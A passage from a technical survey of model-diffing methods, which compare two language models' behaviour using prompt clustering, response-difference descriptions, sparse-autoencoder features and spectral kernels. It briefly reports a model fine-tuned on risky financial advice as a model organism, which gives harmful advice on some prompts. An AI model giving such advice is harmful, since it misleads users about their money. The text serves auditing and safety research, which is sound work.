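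This is good evidence that the method detects strong, general differences, but much weaker evidence that it can locate them, because a persona instruction accompanies every prompt. A more direct test would have been to plant a behaviour in only one cluster and check whether this showed up in the two AUCs.

### Three altered models

Pope and colleagues then examined three real changes to models. Reasoning distillation trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked reasoning from the larger DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge editing rewrote ten facts in Llama 3, and unlearning was meant to make Llama 2 forget Harry Potter. The table gives averages over three runs.

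| Change | Prompt bank | Hypotheses tested | Passed | Within-cluster AUC | Cross-cluster AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.740 | 0.686 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.703 | 0.636 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 | 0.681 |
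| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – |
| | BOLD | 50 | 10 | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.7 | 0.578 | 0.536 |

Distillation changed the model most. The distilled model stuck to the question and presented itself as an AI without goals of its own, while the original wandered off topic and spoke as if it were a person with a life story. Less predictably, the distilled model sometimes introduced Chinese political themes.

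Besides going off on political tangents, the edited model answered personal statements as if they were items in a psychological test, with diagnostic labels and rating scales. Pope and colleagues suspect that the question format of the edits caused these test-like answers. Hypotheses passed in three-quarters of the BOLD clusters but fewer than a third of the Persona categories, which makes sense because the edits changed stored facts about people.

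For unlearning, the zero on Persona is fairly convincing because the unlearning test was the most sensitive of the three, with 400 scored responses per hypothesis, compared with 200 for editing and 120 for distillation. The near-zero on TruthfulQA is less convincing because some hypotheses there described a difference the wrong way round. Such hypotheses have an AUC below 0.5, and the test discards them even if the models do differ.

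The ten unlearning differences on BOLD are small, with AUCs of at most 0.644, and none of them mentions Harry Potter. They also depend on the scorer. When Pope and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other language models as scorers, the total across the three prompt banks fell from 10 to 1 with one and 2 with the other. The total for distillation went from 158 to 160 and 134. A scorer that isn't told which model wrote a response is unlikely to produce a false difference, though it can easily miss a real one, so the damage from unlearning is probably real but slight.

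The number of clusters with a validated hypothesis can understate how many clusters the models differ on. As hypotheses accumulate, the method instructs GPT-5 to avoid themes it has already covered, to steer it away from general differences. This may exclude the most obvious hypothesis for a cluster and leave the cluster without a validated one. On Persona, with Gemini as the scorer, removing the instruction raised the count for knowledge editing from 9 to 18.

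### Clusters that are too broad or too narrow

A deeper problem is that the clusters follow topics. The embedding network is instructed to identify "the topic or theme" of each prompt, but a model's behaviour may not change where the topic does. The unlearned model gave vague or unfinished completions about religious denominations and teaching careers, and invented or contradictory ones about film actors, which suggests that its behaviour changed when a prompt required it to recall specific facts.

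The size of the clusters matters as well. Suppose there are 6,000 held-out prompts, each supplying one scored response, and the models differ on only 60 of them, all on one narrow topic. On those 60 prompts the right hypothesis has an AUC of 0.85. On the rest, the two models' responses get the same spread of scores as A's responses do on the 60. If a share $s$ of a cluster's prompts belongs to the family, the cluster's AUC is then

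$$0.5 + s \times (0.85 - 0.5).$$

Pope and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest AUC that a test will detect 80 per cent of the time. With $N$ scored responses it is

$$0.5 + \frac{z_{1-\alpha} + 0.84}{\sqrt{3N}},$$

where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is larger for stricter tests. Dividing a 5 per cent error rate by the number of clusters, a cautious way to allow for many tests, gives the last column below.

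| Number of clusters | Responses per cluster | Share from the family | AUC in that cluster | Smallest AUC usually detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 10% | 0.535 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 60 | 100% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 100%, in ten clusters | 0.85 | none |

With ten clusters, the 540 unaffected prompts dilute the difference until the test misses it. GPT-5 might not even propose the difference, because on average only two of its 20 example pairs would show it, and there is a 12 per cent chance that none would. With 1,000 clusters the difference is undiluted, but six responses are too few to establish it. Even if all three of A's responses outscored all three of B's, that would happen by luck in one cluster in 20, or about 50 of the 1,000.

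The approach in the middle row works only because the family coincides with a cluster. If the 60 prompts shared a style of wording instead, like the misspelled prompts in the earlier example, they would make up about 1 per cent of every cluster and the AUC would be about 0.504 everywhere. Adding more topic clusters would not fix that, so the grouping has to be based at least partly on the models' behaviour.

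### Letting performance shape the groups

Researchers who study the errors of a single model encountered this problem earlier and called it slice discovery. *Domino* (2022) defines the task as finding subgroups that a domain expert would recognise and on which a classifier does worse than on other data by more than a chosen margin. The subgroups need to be recognisable because, as *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out, a random handful of misclassified images has a high error rate but is unlikely to have anything in common. A real group can also be too broad. *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives the example of errors on men with blond hair, which may hide separate problems with young men and with men who have rosy cheeks.

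Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026), in *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering*, apply a similar idea to the relative performance of many language models. Their data are prompts with a few recorded comparisons each, of the form "this model's response beat that one's". Each cluster $k$ has a centre $c_k$ among the embeddings and a list of strengths, one per model. The gap between two models' strengths gives the chance that one beats the other, by the same formula as in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*. The misfit between prompt $t$, with embedding $x_t$, and cluster $k$ is

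$$\ell(t,k) = \ell_{\text{comp}}(t,k) - \lambda\, x_t \cdot c_k.$$

The term $\ell_{\text{comp}}$ is large when the cluster's strengths predict the prompt's comparisons badly, and $x_t \cdot c_k$ is large when the prompt resembles the cluster in meaning. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Since a prompt may need several abilities, it can belong partly to several clusters, with shares

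$$r_{tk} = \frac{e^{-\ell(t,k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{-\ell(t,j)/T}}.$$

A small $T$ gives almost the whole share to the best-fitting cluster. The algorithm alternates between the clusters and the shares:

1. Give every prompt random shares.
2. Move each centre to the average of the prompts, weighted by their shares, and refit the cluster's strengths with the same weights.
3. Recompute the shares from the formula above, and return to step 2 until they settle.

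Wu and colleagues tested this on three public collections of results from 11 to 16 models, with seven comparisons per prompt and 30 clusters. They measured how much better the clusters predicted comparisons on new prompts than a single ranking of the models did. To assign a new prompt to a cluster, the method used either the prompt's text alone or its text and one comparison between two randomly chosen models. The table gives the average gain over the single ranking.

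| Clusters built from | New prompt placed by text alone | By text and one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 6.0% | 8.1% |
| Embeddings and comparisons | 7.0% | 26.1% |

The main result is the 18-point difference in the last column. With text alone the advantage is one point, so most of the benefit depends on having already seen two models answer the new prompt. That extra comparison uses the same recorded responses as the comparisons to be predicted, so a lucky answer can count in both. Wu and colleagues report a similar advantage of 17.6 points over human subject labels, but the labelled groups didn't get the extra comparison.

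Even so, the results support the suspicion about topics. Ranking models separately within each of the 57 subjects of the MMLU benchmark predicted new comparisons less well than a single overall ranking did. Clusters built from embeddings alone hardly matched clusters built from comparisons alone, scoring 0.02 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that mismatch must be noise, because there were so few comparisons per prompt. The combined method split one chemistry cluster into questions about interpreting measurements and questions about designing something under constraints.

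The number of clusters also affected the results. On one set of MMLU-Pro results, the gain from the combined method rose from 10 per cent with five clusters to almost 20 per cent with 30 clusters, then fell to 14 per cent with 100. Clustering by embeddings alone did slightly worse than no clustering once there were 80 clusters. Wu and colleagues recommend 20 to 50 clusters, although the right number for another prompt bank will depend on its size and variety.

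This method would need some adaptation for model diffing. With only two models, each cluster's list of strengths reduces to one number, the advantage of one model over the other. Much of the information that shaped these clusters came from the other models and would be lost. Like any preference score, these comparisons also miss differences in style between equally good responses.

### Grouping words by how well each model predicts them

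*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) puts the models' behaviour directly into the embedding. The method compares how well two models predict existing text and doesn't use generated answers. It groups single words in context, such as "were" in "if you were".

The method represents each word in a large body of text as a list of 770 numbers. The first 768 are an embedding that reflects the word and its context, and the last two are the probabilities that the two models assigned to the word, given the preceding text. These two would otherwise have almost no influence, so Tjuatja and Neubig scale them up until they make up 70 per cent of the list's total magnitude. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each list as a few active features, then finds recurring combinations of context and probability.

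Each feature defines a group of up to 50 words that activate it most strongly. The method keeps a group if the typical gap between the models' probabilities exceeds 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than about 2.7 times the other's. A language model labels the groups, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels.

The 70 per cent weighting is a compromise, like $\lambda$ in evidence-calibrated clustering. With more weight on the probabilities, the same model is ahead more consistently across the words in a group, but the words are less similar in meaning. At 90 per cent, three-fifths of the features never became active.

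The researchers ran the method on about 80 million words of web pages, code, books and academic papers, with models from the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 families. Their baseline was perplexity, an overall measure of how badly a model predicts text. The larger models were better at predicting dialect and old spellings, such as "wood" for "would". The chat version of the smaller Llama had a much worse perplexity than the original, 13.9 against 9.9, but it did better in 17 of the 26 groups the method found, including the "if you were" group and exclamation marks after emotional statements.

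The method found the most groups when comparing Llama and OLMo models of the same size, even though their perplexities differed by less than 0.1. Here too, separate differences in word prediction cancelled out in the average. But the number of groups is only a rough guide to how much two models differ. Of the five groups in which the smaller OLMo model beat the larger one, four describe the same stock reference to illustrations in HTML files. Repeating the training from a different random start also yields a partly different set of groups.

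Many of the Llama-OLMo groups concern tabs, spaces and quotation marks. These groups may partly reflect differences in how the two models split text into tokens, which Tjuatja and Neubig acknowledge as a source of noise.

Tjuatja and Neubig tested whether the model that predicts a word better also writes it more often. They generated 500 texts from each of the two larger models without any prompt, then counted how often each model produced eight strings chosen from the groups. Six of the strings, including tabs, commas and "https", differed significantly in the predicted direction. A seventh, "morrow" as in the old spelling "to-morrow", was too rare to test, but in a larger sample of 5,000 texts it appeared 20 times from Llama and never from OLMo. The link between prediction and writing therefore holds reasonably well for simple strings. Because the texts had no prompts, the test can't confirm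 that the models also write differently in the contexts that the groups describe.

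## Describing how responses differ, then grouping the descriptions

Grouping the prompts first works best when the groups match the difference between the models, which is hard to arrange before anyone knows what that difference is. Another approach is to have a language model describe how the two responses to each prompt differ, then group the descriptions. If one model is chattier than the other on a hundred unrelated topics, the descriptions will be similar and end up in the same group.

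### Traits that identify a model

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, introduced a method of this kind, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They look for "vibes", meaning scales on which one text can be higher or lower than another, such as the scale from formal to friendly. The method works in rounds:

1. Show GPT-4o 20 prompts with both models' responses, five prompts at a time, and ask for scales on which the models differ. Merge the scales that overlap and keep at most ten.
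2. Ask two cheaper judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, which response is higher on each scale. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.
3. Combine the verdicts on prompt $i$ into a score $\nu_i$, which is 1 if A's response is higher, −1 if B's is higher, and 0 if they tie or the scale doesn't apply.
4. Discard a scale if the judges barely agree with each other (a Cohen's kappa below 0.2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Also discard it if its average score over all $N$ prompts,
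$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nu_i,$$
is within 0.05 of zero.
5. Fit a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns the scores on the remaining scales into a guess about which model wrote which response.
6. Return to step 1 with the pairs that the regression got wrong, and ask for scales that aren't on the list yet.

The last step improves the results. Dunlap and colleagues used conversations from Chatbot Arena that compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. The scales correctly identified the model in 69 per cent of held-out pairs after one round and 80 per cent after three. Ten generic scales that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any of the responses reached 72 per cent, slightly better than the scales produced after one round.

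On these scales, Llama rated as friendlier and funnier than its rivals, with more formatting and fewer remarks about ethics. The scales predicted visitors' votes only about 60 per cent of the time, no better than the generic list.

The method can find differences that a test score misses. In one comparison, the researchers kept only the mathematics problems that GPT-4o and Llama 405B had both answered correctly, so the models did not differ in correctness. Using five scales, they could still identify the model in 97 per cent of pairs, mainly because Llama put its working under headings and explained every small step.

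The proposer misses some differences. In an earlier study, 200 people compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. VibeCheck recovered most of the differences they reported, but not their observation that ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts. Repeated runs can also produce different scales.

### One description for every pair

In most of Dunlap and colleagues' experiments, VibeCheck proposed its scales from at most 60 pairs of responses. Kempf and colleagues extended the idea in the study that compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and their pipeline describes every pair:

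1. Send 1,000 prompts to both models and collect one response from each. For every prompt, ask Gemini 2.5 Flash to list the differences between the two responses and to name the model that shows each one more strongly.
2. Replace "Model A" and "Model B" in each description with a neutral placeholder, keeping a record of the original names. Then embed the descriptions.
3. Compress the embeddings to 30 dimensions and cluster them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions, so nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance.
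4. Ask Gemini to summarise each cluster as one testable hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
5. Look up the original names and assign the hypothesis to the model that most of the descriptions named. Discard the cluster if that model accounts for less than 65 per cent of them.

A judge then reads the same 1,000 pairs and rejects any hypothesis whose direction they contradict.

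The 65 per cent rule depends on removing the names in step 2. Suppose 100 descriptions mention length, with 55 calling A's response longer and 45 calling B's longer. If the names were left in, the clustering could split these into two unanimous groups, and the pipeline would report both that A writes more and that B writes more. Removing the names puts all 100 descriptions in one cluster. A's share is only 55 per cent, so the pipeline discards the cluster as noise.

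### Sparse autoencoders as a ready-made list of descriptions

Both of these methods ask a language model to write descriptions from scratch. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) instead starts from a fixed list of tens of thousands of properties and checks every response for all of them at once. The list comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network that BehaviorBox applies to words and their probabilities.

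When a language model reads a text, it represents each token internally as a list of numbers, called its activation. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite the activation $x$ as a longer list $a$, and then to rebuild the original from it:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

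The function $\sigma$ sets many entries of $a$ to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to balance two competing goals, keeping the rebuilt $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ and keeping as few entries of $a$ active as possible. As a result, each entry tends to respond to one recognisable concept. One might be active on mentions of dogs, for example, and zero almost everywhere else. These entries are the SAE's features. To label a feature, a language model reads ten passages that activate it and ten that don't, and writes down what distinguishes them.

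Jiang and colleagues used an existing SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama acts here as a "reader" and need not be one of the models under comparison. The method therefore works on closed models, because the only activations it needs are those of the reader. Comparing two models takes four steps:

1. Have the reader process each response. For every feature $j$, record its maximum activation over the tokens of the response, $v_j = \max_i a_{ij}$.
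2. Count the feature as present in the response if $v_j$ is above zero.
3. Calculate the share of each model's responses that contain the feature, and rank the features by the difference between the two shares.
4. Relabel the 200 features with the largest differences, using passages from the responses themselves. Then have a language model condense them into at most ten hypotheses.

To find what is distinctive about one model among many, step 3 subtracts the highest share found in any of the other models.

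Taking the maximum keeps the method simple, but one passing mention then counts as much as a whole response on the subject. A longer response also has more chances to activate any given feature because it has more tokens, so a difference in length could show up as differences in unrelated features.

The fixed list is also a limitation, because the method can't report a property for which the SAE has no feature. When Jiang and colleagues switched to a much smaller reader, Gemma 2 2B, the method recovered known differences notably less well. In a related test, they planted Croatian texts with many emojis in a larger collection. The smallest SAE they tried failed to find the link between Croatian and emojis, probably because none of its labels mentioned Croatian or Slavic languages. Only 61,521 of the Llama SAE's 65,536 features came with labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because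 its developer removed many features related to harmful content, which are among those a safety auditor would most want.

### Known differences, new findings and costs

Jiang and colleagues first tried the method on collections with known differences. One test compared descriptions of films in one genre with descriptions of films in others. For the other test, GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot responses in 13 tones, and the method had to identify each tone. GPT-5 scored how well the top five features matched the right answer, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related meaning and 0 for an unrelated one.

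| Method | Film genres | Tones |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5, asked for the main difference | 0.90 | 0.78 |

For the "action" genre, the SAE produced a correct feature, about action plots and dramatic confrontations. For the "organized" tone, it produced one that is only related, about transitions between questions and answers in teaching material. Both the SAE and simply asking GPT-5 clearly work on differences this large, but these scores give no reason to prefer the SAE, and GPT-5 did better on genres.

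The evidence for the SAE comes from comparisons of real models, in which Jiang and colleagues used two baselines adapted from VibeCheck's first stage. Both baselines describe the differences prompt by prompt, then either summarise or cluster the descriptions. One comparison set xAI's Grok-4 against nine other leading models of 2025 on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4's share of responses asking the user for more context was 46 percentage points higher than that of the next-highest model, GPT-5. The gap was the same for offers of further help, and disclaimers about an answer's reliability were 20 points more common than in any other model. One prompt, a riddle about eggs in a carton, ended by asking how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket and answered several possible versions of the question.

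The clustering baseline also found Grok-4's offers of further help, with the same 46-point gap. But on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the SAE found that the model opens with phrases such as "Of course!" more often than any other model, with a gap of 51 points. The baseline's version was vaguer, describing engaging and appreciative opening remarks, and had a gap of only 13 points. Overall, the SAE's hypotheses were more specific and, on average, corresponded to larger differences in frequency.

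The SAE was also cheaper. The table gives the number of tokens, in millions, that each method processed to produce its hypotheses.

| Comparison | SAE | Describe and summarise | Describe and cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| Two models (LLaVA-Next and Vicuna) | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One model with and without an added instruction | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

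Jiang and colleagues summarise this as a cost two to eight times lower. The eightfold reduction applies when comparing many models, because the reader processes each response once and its features can be reused in every later comparison, while the baselines start again each time. For two models, the SAE roughly halves the number of tokens.

### The same test for both methods

Two months after Jiang and colleagues' paper appeared, Kempf and colleagues ran the two approaches side by side. They used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to find hypotheses, and another 500 to test them. For each hypothesis $h$ and each held-out prompt, a judge decided which response showed the behaviour more strongly, without knowing which model the hypothesis named. The verdict $J_i$ is 1 if the judge chose the model that the hypothesis named, −1 if it chose the other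 model, and 0 if it chose neither. Two numbers then describe the hypothesis:

$$f(h) = \frac{\#\{i : J_i \neq 0\}}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(h) = \frac{\#\{i : J_i = 1\}}{\#\{i : J_i \neq 0\}}.$$

The frequency $f$ is the share of the $n$ prompts on which the behaviour appeared at all. The accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the hypothesis predicted the right model.

Earlier work used a single score, the share of correct verdicts minus the share of incorrect ones. In terms of the two new measures, that score is

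$$f(h)\,\bigl(2\,\mathrm{acc}(h) - 1\bigr).$$

Kempf and colleagues object that this score does not distinguish a rare but reliable difference from a faint general tendency. A hypothesis that applies to 10 per cent of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, and so does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55 per cent of the time. VibeCheck's average score $S$ has the same weakness, because it is also the share of verdicts in one direction minus the share in the other.

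The table shows some hypotheses from two of the three model pairs tested. One model in the first pair was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that researchers had trained on risky financial advice, as a model organism for harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the training topic. The values in the last column come from the formula above.

| Pair | Hypothesis about the trained or newer model | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Single score |
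|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Descriptions | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
| | Gives much shorter responses | Descriptions | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
| | Gives harmful or counter-intuitive advice with too much confidence | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 |
| Gemini versions | Uses tables to organise information | Descriptions | 96.5% | 11.4% | 0.11 |
| | Uses more of the characters that make up a table | SAE | 95.7% | 9.2% | 0.08 |
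| | Divides responses into headed sections | Descriptions | 70.0% | 87.4% | 0.35 |
| | Uses more mathematical symbols in technical contexts | SAE | 78.7% | 18.8% | 0.11 |

The most worrying hypothesis in the table has the lowest single score. Its frequency of 3.4 per cent is 17 of the 500 prompts, and the judge chose the trained model on all 17. If the judge had chosen by coin flip, this would happen about once in 131,000 attempts, so the difference is rare but well established. VibeCheck discards scales with an average score below 0.05, so it would have discarded this one.

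Only the description-based method detected that the risky-finance model wrote much shorter responses. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the average length, which was 68.1 tokens against 495.8 for the original model. The SAE probably missed the difference because its features respond to individual tokens, and response length isn't a property of any single token. The SAE's hypothesis about harmful advice applied to five times as many prompts, but it is broader and combines several claims, so the two frequencies aren't directly comparable.

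For the Gemini versions, an independent text search found that tables had risen to 13.9 per cent of the preview's responses, which is consistent with the judge's frequency of 11.4 per cent. The description-based method and the SAE both found this change, but the first method's output referred to tables and the second's to pipe characters and hyphens.

That contrast held throughout the study. Three language models rated how abstract each hypothesis was, from 1 for a pattern in single tokens to 5 for a general way of behaving. Across the three pairs of models, the description-based method averaged between 3.8 and 4.3, and the SAE between 2.4 and 3.5. Kempf and colleagues conclude that the methods are otherwise comparable. This seems right for the two specially trained models, one of which assumes its user is female, where both methods averaged above 87 per cent accuracy. On the Gemini versions,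 the SAE was more accurate, at 72 per cent against 63. That was the only pair in which nobody had planted a behaviour, so it is the closest of the three to ordinary use.

A third method, from Kempf and colleagues, compared the models token by token. They scored the same response with both models and looked for the positions where the predictions disagreed most. At each position they divided the KL divergence between the two predictions by the sum of their entropies, which measure how uncertain each prediction is. This favours positions where the models make fairly confident but different predictions. They then sampled 20 short continuations from each model at the highest-scoring positions. The method located disagreements very precisely, but nearly all of them were trivial. At one position, for example, one model always began a heading and the other always switched to bold type.

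### Why one study found an advantage and the other didn't

The two results conflict less than the papers' summaries suggest, because the tests differed in at least four ways.

The number of models is probably the most important. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the SAE had its clearest advantage when comparing one model with nine others. Its hypotheses passed the judge's check more often, and together they covered more of the responses in which the chosen model stood out. With only two models, the methods' hypotheses passed at similar rates, and the SAE's coverage was the same or slightly worse. Jiang and colleagues say that language models remain useful for simple two-model comparisons, the only kind that Kempf and colleagues tested.

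The description-based method also improved between the studies. Jiang and colleagues' clustering baseline always formed ten clusters and labelled each from the five descriptions nearest its centre. Kempf and colleagues set the number of clusters from the data, hid the model names and dropped clusters without a clear direction.

They also changed the SAE method. The original version gave the reader only the response. But "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?", so they included the prompt as well and counted features only in the response. (*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper from the same month, similarly counts only the features in the agents' own output when tracking how features change during training.) They also asked for 40 hypotheses instead of the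 original ten, which brings in weaker ones.

Finally, the judges had different tasks. Jiang and colleagues' judge read one response at a time and answered yes or no, using the same responses that had suggested the hypotheses. This suits a concrete property such as "opens with an enthusiastic phrase", but it is harder to apply to a comparison such as "more concise", and the description-based method tends to produce comparisons. Kempf and colleagues' judge saw both responses together, on new prompts, so it could test comparative hypotheses more fairly.

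Neither study gives a strong reason to prefer either method when comparing two models. The SAE is better at detecting exact formatting and phrasing, while the description-based method is better at finding general changes such as length. For a large set of models, the SAE has performed better and costs far less.

### How a pooled description loses the location

None of these hypotheses comes with a list of prompts. Knowing that the risky-finance model gives harmful advice on 3.4 per cent of prompts doesn't tell a user which prompts to worry about. The overall frequency is an average over prompt families,

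$$f(h) = \sum_c w_c\, f_c(h),$$

where $w_c$ is the share of prompts in family $c$ and $f_c(h)$ is the frequency within it. If a tenth of the prompts were about money, 3.4 per cent overall could mean 34 per cent of those prompts and none of the others. It could equally mean 3.4 per cent of every family. Those would be very different models to deploy.

Some hypotheses mention a setting, such as the one about mathematical symbols "in technical or scientific contexts". But neither method tests the setting separately. The judge decides only which response better fits the whole description, so the setting is at most a clue to where the models differ.

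VibeCheck always compares two responses to the same prompt, but it pools very different prompts when it proposes and scores its scales. Pope and colleagues criticise it for not controlling the prompts, which they say makes it hard to separate changes in the model from changes in context. This is too strong as a general criticism, because the prompts are matched within each comparison, but their method does avoid the pooling by writing a separate hypothesis for each prompt cluster.

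Dunlap and colleagues partly addressed the problem by running VibeCheck separately on prompts about science and coding and on prompts about writing and general chat. The two runs produced different scales. The first included one for how thoroughly code handles errors, and the second included ones for humour, empathy and imaginative storytelling. After one round, the scales identified the model in 65 per cent of science and coding pairs and 74 per cent of writing pairs. Users' preferences also varied by topic. Responses with humour and emotional language tended to win votes on writing prompts and lose them on technical ones. However, two groups show only very coarsely where the models differ, and each additional group needs its own run.

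### Recovering the location with a tally

A cheaper solution is to keep the prompt attached to each description. Suppose that a pipeline like Kempf and colleagues' has compared A and B on 1,000 prompts, and that one cluster contains 80 descriptions about safety warnings. In 60 of them B gives more warnings, and in 20 A does. B's share is 75 per cent, so the cluster survives, and the pipeline reports that B adds more warnings. The net gap is 40 prompts in 1,000, or 4 percentage points, which sounds like a mild general habit. The researcher then looks up the topic of the prompt behind each description:

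| Topic | Prompts | B warns more | A warns more | Net gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50 | 36 | 2 | 68 points |
| Coding | 400 | 8 | 6 | 0.5 points |
| Writing | 350 | 10 | 8 | 0.6 points |
| Everything else | 200 | 6 | 4 | 1 point |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 20 | 4 points |

The habit is almost entirely medical. Outside medicine, the gap is 6 prompts in 950. Dividing by the number of prompts in each topic matters because common topics tend to produce higher raw counts. In this table, writing supplies more descriptions of B's warnings than coding or the "everything else" row, but its gap is tiny.

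The tally should come before the 65 per cent rule. For example, a second cluster might be about length, with A's response longer on 60 coding prompts and 10 writing prompts, and B's longer on 10 coding prompts and 60 writing prompts. Each model accounts for 70 of the 140 descriptions, so the rule discards the cluster, even though within each topic one model's response is longer six times as often as the other's. The opposite differences cancel, as they do in a total score, which is the problem this method was meant to avoid.

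The counts in such a table are only a first estimate. The descriptions cover whatever stands out in a pair, so they may omit a warning when the two responses also differ in more obvious ways. To get a better estimate, the researcher can give a judge the finished hypothesis along with every pair in every topic, ideally on held-out prompts, and average the verdicts $J_i$ within each topic. The researcher must also choose the categories. Topic is the usual choice, but the same descriptions can be tallied again by language, length or spelling with almost no extra work, which is an advantage over methods that fix the groups before the comparison.

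### Pairing features of prompts with features of responses

SAE features offer a way to avoid choosing the categories by hand, since the reader can tag the prompts as well as the responses. Jiang and colleagues then look for a prompt feature $i$ and a response feature $j$ that occur together more often than chance would predict. Their measure is normalised pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)},$$

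where $P(i,j)$ is the share of prompt-response pairs with both features. It is 0 if the features are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together.

They used this to study five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and kept the roughly 70 feature pairs whose link grew stronger with each release. They chose one pair largely because it looked interesting. It linked a prompt feature for role-play with a response feature for poetic descriptions of nature, which they relabelled as treating objects as if they were alive. On 185 newly written role-play prompts, this habit became more common from model to model, and GPT-5 showed it almost every time. The test supports the change on role-play prompts but doesn't show that it is limited to them, because it included no other kinds.

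Another case, involving Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from Llama 3.1 8B, comes closer to a full answer. In 10,000 of Tülu's training examples, Jiang and colleagues found a link between mathematical prompts and responses expressing hope, which came from the sentence "I hope it is correct". Tülu had learned to write this sentence, whereas Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never did. The researchers then tried new prompts that combined five suspected triggers in different ways. Questions with several parts and a named character were the most likely to trigger the sentence, even though some were about coding. These results identify both the difference and the kind of prompt that produces it, a kind that sorting by topic would have missed. However, the search relied on the training data, which outsiders seldom have.

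For two arbitrary models, a researcher could calculate the link between every prompt feature and every response feature in each model, then look for the links that differ most. But 61,521 labelled features on each side make nearly 3.8 billion pairs, and with 1,000 prompts, a great many of those links would differ noticeably by chance.

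## Spectral comparison of prompts and outputs together

Spectral methods can also combine prompt features with response features. They summarise each model's combinations in a matrix, subtract one matrix from the other, and find the few directions in which the matrices differ most. This avoids testing each combination separately. The name comes from the spectrum of a matrix, which is its set of eigenvalues.

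The main example is PromptSplit, which Lotfian and colleagues released in February 2026 and published at ICML later that year. It extends KEN and FINC, two methods from the same research group that compare models' outputs without using the prompts.

### Kernels, covariance and eigenvectors

All three methods measure similarity with a kernel, usually the Gaussian kernel, which for two embeddings $x$ and $x'$ is

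$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls.

Every kernel has a feature map $\phi$, which turns an item into a list of numbers such that

$$k(x,x') = \phi(x)^\top \phi(x').$$

The right-hand side is an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Since $k(x,x)=1$, every list has geometric length 1. If two items have similarity 0, their lists are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. For the Gaussian kernel, each list has infinitely many entries, so in practice the methods use either the similarities alone or a finite approximation of each list.

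The covariance matrix of a model's $n$ outputs is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top.$$

Each entry of $C$ records how strongly two features occur together, on average, across the outputs. (Statisticians usually subtract the average feature list first. These methods don't, and as a result the eigenvalues behave like frequencies.)

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it, and the eigenvalue is the stretch factor. In symbols, $Cv = \lambda v$. Suppose a model draws cats 70 per cent of the time and dogs 30 per cent of the time. Let all the cats have the same feature list $c$ and all the dogs the list $d$, with $c$ and $d$ orthogonal. Then

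$$C = 0.7\,cc^\top + 0.3\,dd^\top, \qquad Cc = 0.7\,c, \qquad Cd = 0.3\,d.$$

The two eigenvectors correspond to the two types of picture, and the eigenvalues are their frequencies. This holds only approximately for real pictures, because cats don't all look the same and they have something in common with dogs. The approximation is good when each type forms a tight group far from the others.

### Subtracting one model's outputs from another's

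Zhang, Li and Farnia (2024), in *An Interpretable Evaluation of Entropy-based Novelty of Generative Models*, introduced KEN, short for Kernel-based Entropic Novelty. It subtracts a multiple of model B's covariance matrix from model A's,

$$\Lambda = C_A - \eta\, C_B,$$

and looks at the eigenvectors of the result. The number $\eta$ sets how much more often A must produce something before it counts. The table shows the effect for two models that draw three kinds of animal, again with orthogonal features.

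| Picture | Share of A's outputs | Share of B's outputs | Eigenvalue, $\eta = 1$ | Eigenvalue, $\eta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
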